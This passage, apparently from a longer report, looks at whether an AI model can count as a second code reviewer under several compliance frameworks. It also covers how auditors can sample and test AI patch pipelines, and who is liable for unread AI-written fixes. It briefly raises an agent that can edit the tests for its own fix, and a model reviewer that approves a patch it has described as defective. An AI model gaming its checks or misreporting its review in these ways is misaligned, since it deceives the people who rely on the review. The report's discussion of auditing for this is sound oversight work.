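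- NIST's framework defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools, with or without a person. A model's check is therefore analysis. But the framework lets an organisation choose either or both.
- The SOC 2 criteria don't rule out a model. The auditor has to judge whether the control is good enough for what the company promises its customers.
- DORA requires testers with a suitable reputation, professional standing and insurance. Those conditions fit a firm and its staff, who can use AI tools but cannot name a model as the tester.
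- The Cyber Resilience Act does not require a second reviewer for each fix, so the question doesn't arise.
- SLSA, which is voluntary, has the clearest answer. The highest level of its newer rules for source code requires two trusted persons to agree to a change, and it defines a trusted person as a human.

A model therefore cannot be the second person where a text requires a person, but several of these texts let a company do without a second person. Meeting the rule is also weak evidence of how independent a check is.

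| Who checks the fix | What the checker still has in common with the author |
|---|---|
| A fresh session of the same model | The model's blind spots, the description of the flaw and the operator |
| A model from another company | The description, the visible tests and the operator |
| A colleague on the same team | Deadlines and beliefs about how the program works |
| A separate security team | The employer |
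| An outside firm | A client who pays the bill and sets the scope |
| A regulator | Often, the records that the company supplies |

### Samples and the pipeline itself

Auditors seldom examine every change. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes r2* (2022) reports that the revised standard removed references to sampling from the test procedures so that assessors could choose samples to suit what they were testing. A small sample can miss a rare failure. If 2% of a company's AI-written fixes went live without a real review, a random sample of 25 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would need a sample of about 150 for a 95% chance. If a random sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

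An auditor can check whether a step happened for every change, without sampling. A script can compare all merged changes with the approval log and list those with no approval, or with an approval for a different version. The auditor can then use the available time to judge how well people did the work on a smaller sample, by rerunning the tests, tracing the flaw and asking the reviewer to explain the fix. It makes sense to draw more of that sample from login and cryptography code than from routine updates.

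With thousands of fixes a month, the auditor also has to examine the pipeline that produces them. That means checking which rules were in force throughout the period, who could change them, what each agent had permission to do, and whether the agent that wrote a fix could edit the tests for that fix.

For conventional software, auditors often test an automated control once and then check that nobody has changed it, because the same program treats every case alike. This doesn't work for a model that reviews patches, because its success with one patch is weak evidence about the next. A new model version or prompt can also change its error rate even if the rest of the pipeline stays the same, so the company should treat either as a change to the control and test it again.

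Auditors can test the pipeline with known bad fixes, just as they can test human reviewers. If the pipeline stops 18 out of 30, the true rate for fixes of that kind is probably between about 40% and 77%. That range is wide, but approval records alone provide no estimate of the rate. PCI SSC similarly recommends that assessors test their AI tools against known benchmarks and have someone other than the tool's developer validate the output.

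### Who is liable if nobody read the change?

Suppose the chat company's pipeline had merged the fix that silently cuts long messages without anyone reading the patch, and a shortened command then deleted a customer's backups. The company could not blame the model, which has no legal standing or money to pay damages. PCI SSC says of AI in its guidance for assessors that "as a tool it cannot be held responsible", and leaves responsibility with the lead assessor and the assessment company. DORA likewise makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for the firm's technology risks, however much of the work the firm automates.

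The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which can include the loss of personal data, but need not prove fault. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control, so holding back every AI-written fix until someone has time to read it also carries a legal risk. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

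A business customer would have to rely mainly on its contract or on a negligence claim, which would depend on whether automatic merging was reasonable for that kind of change. A company with measured error rates, a written rule and a named person who accepted the risk would be in a better position than one that had simply left auto-merge on. How much better is unclear, because there is little case law on AI-written patches.

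Records can also count against a company. For example, a log may show that a model reviewer described the defect but approved the patch anyway, and that nobody read the reviewer's comment. Deleting the log would be risky too, because under the directive a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
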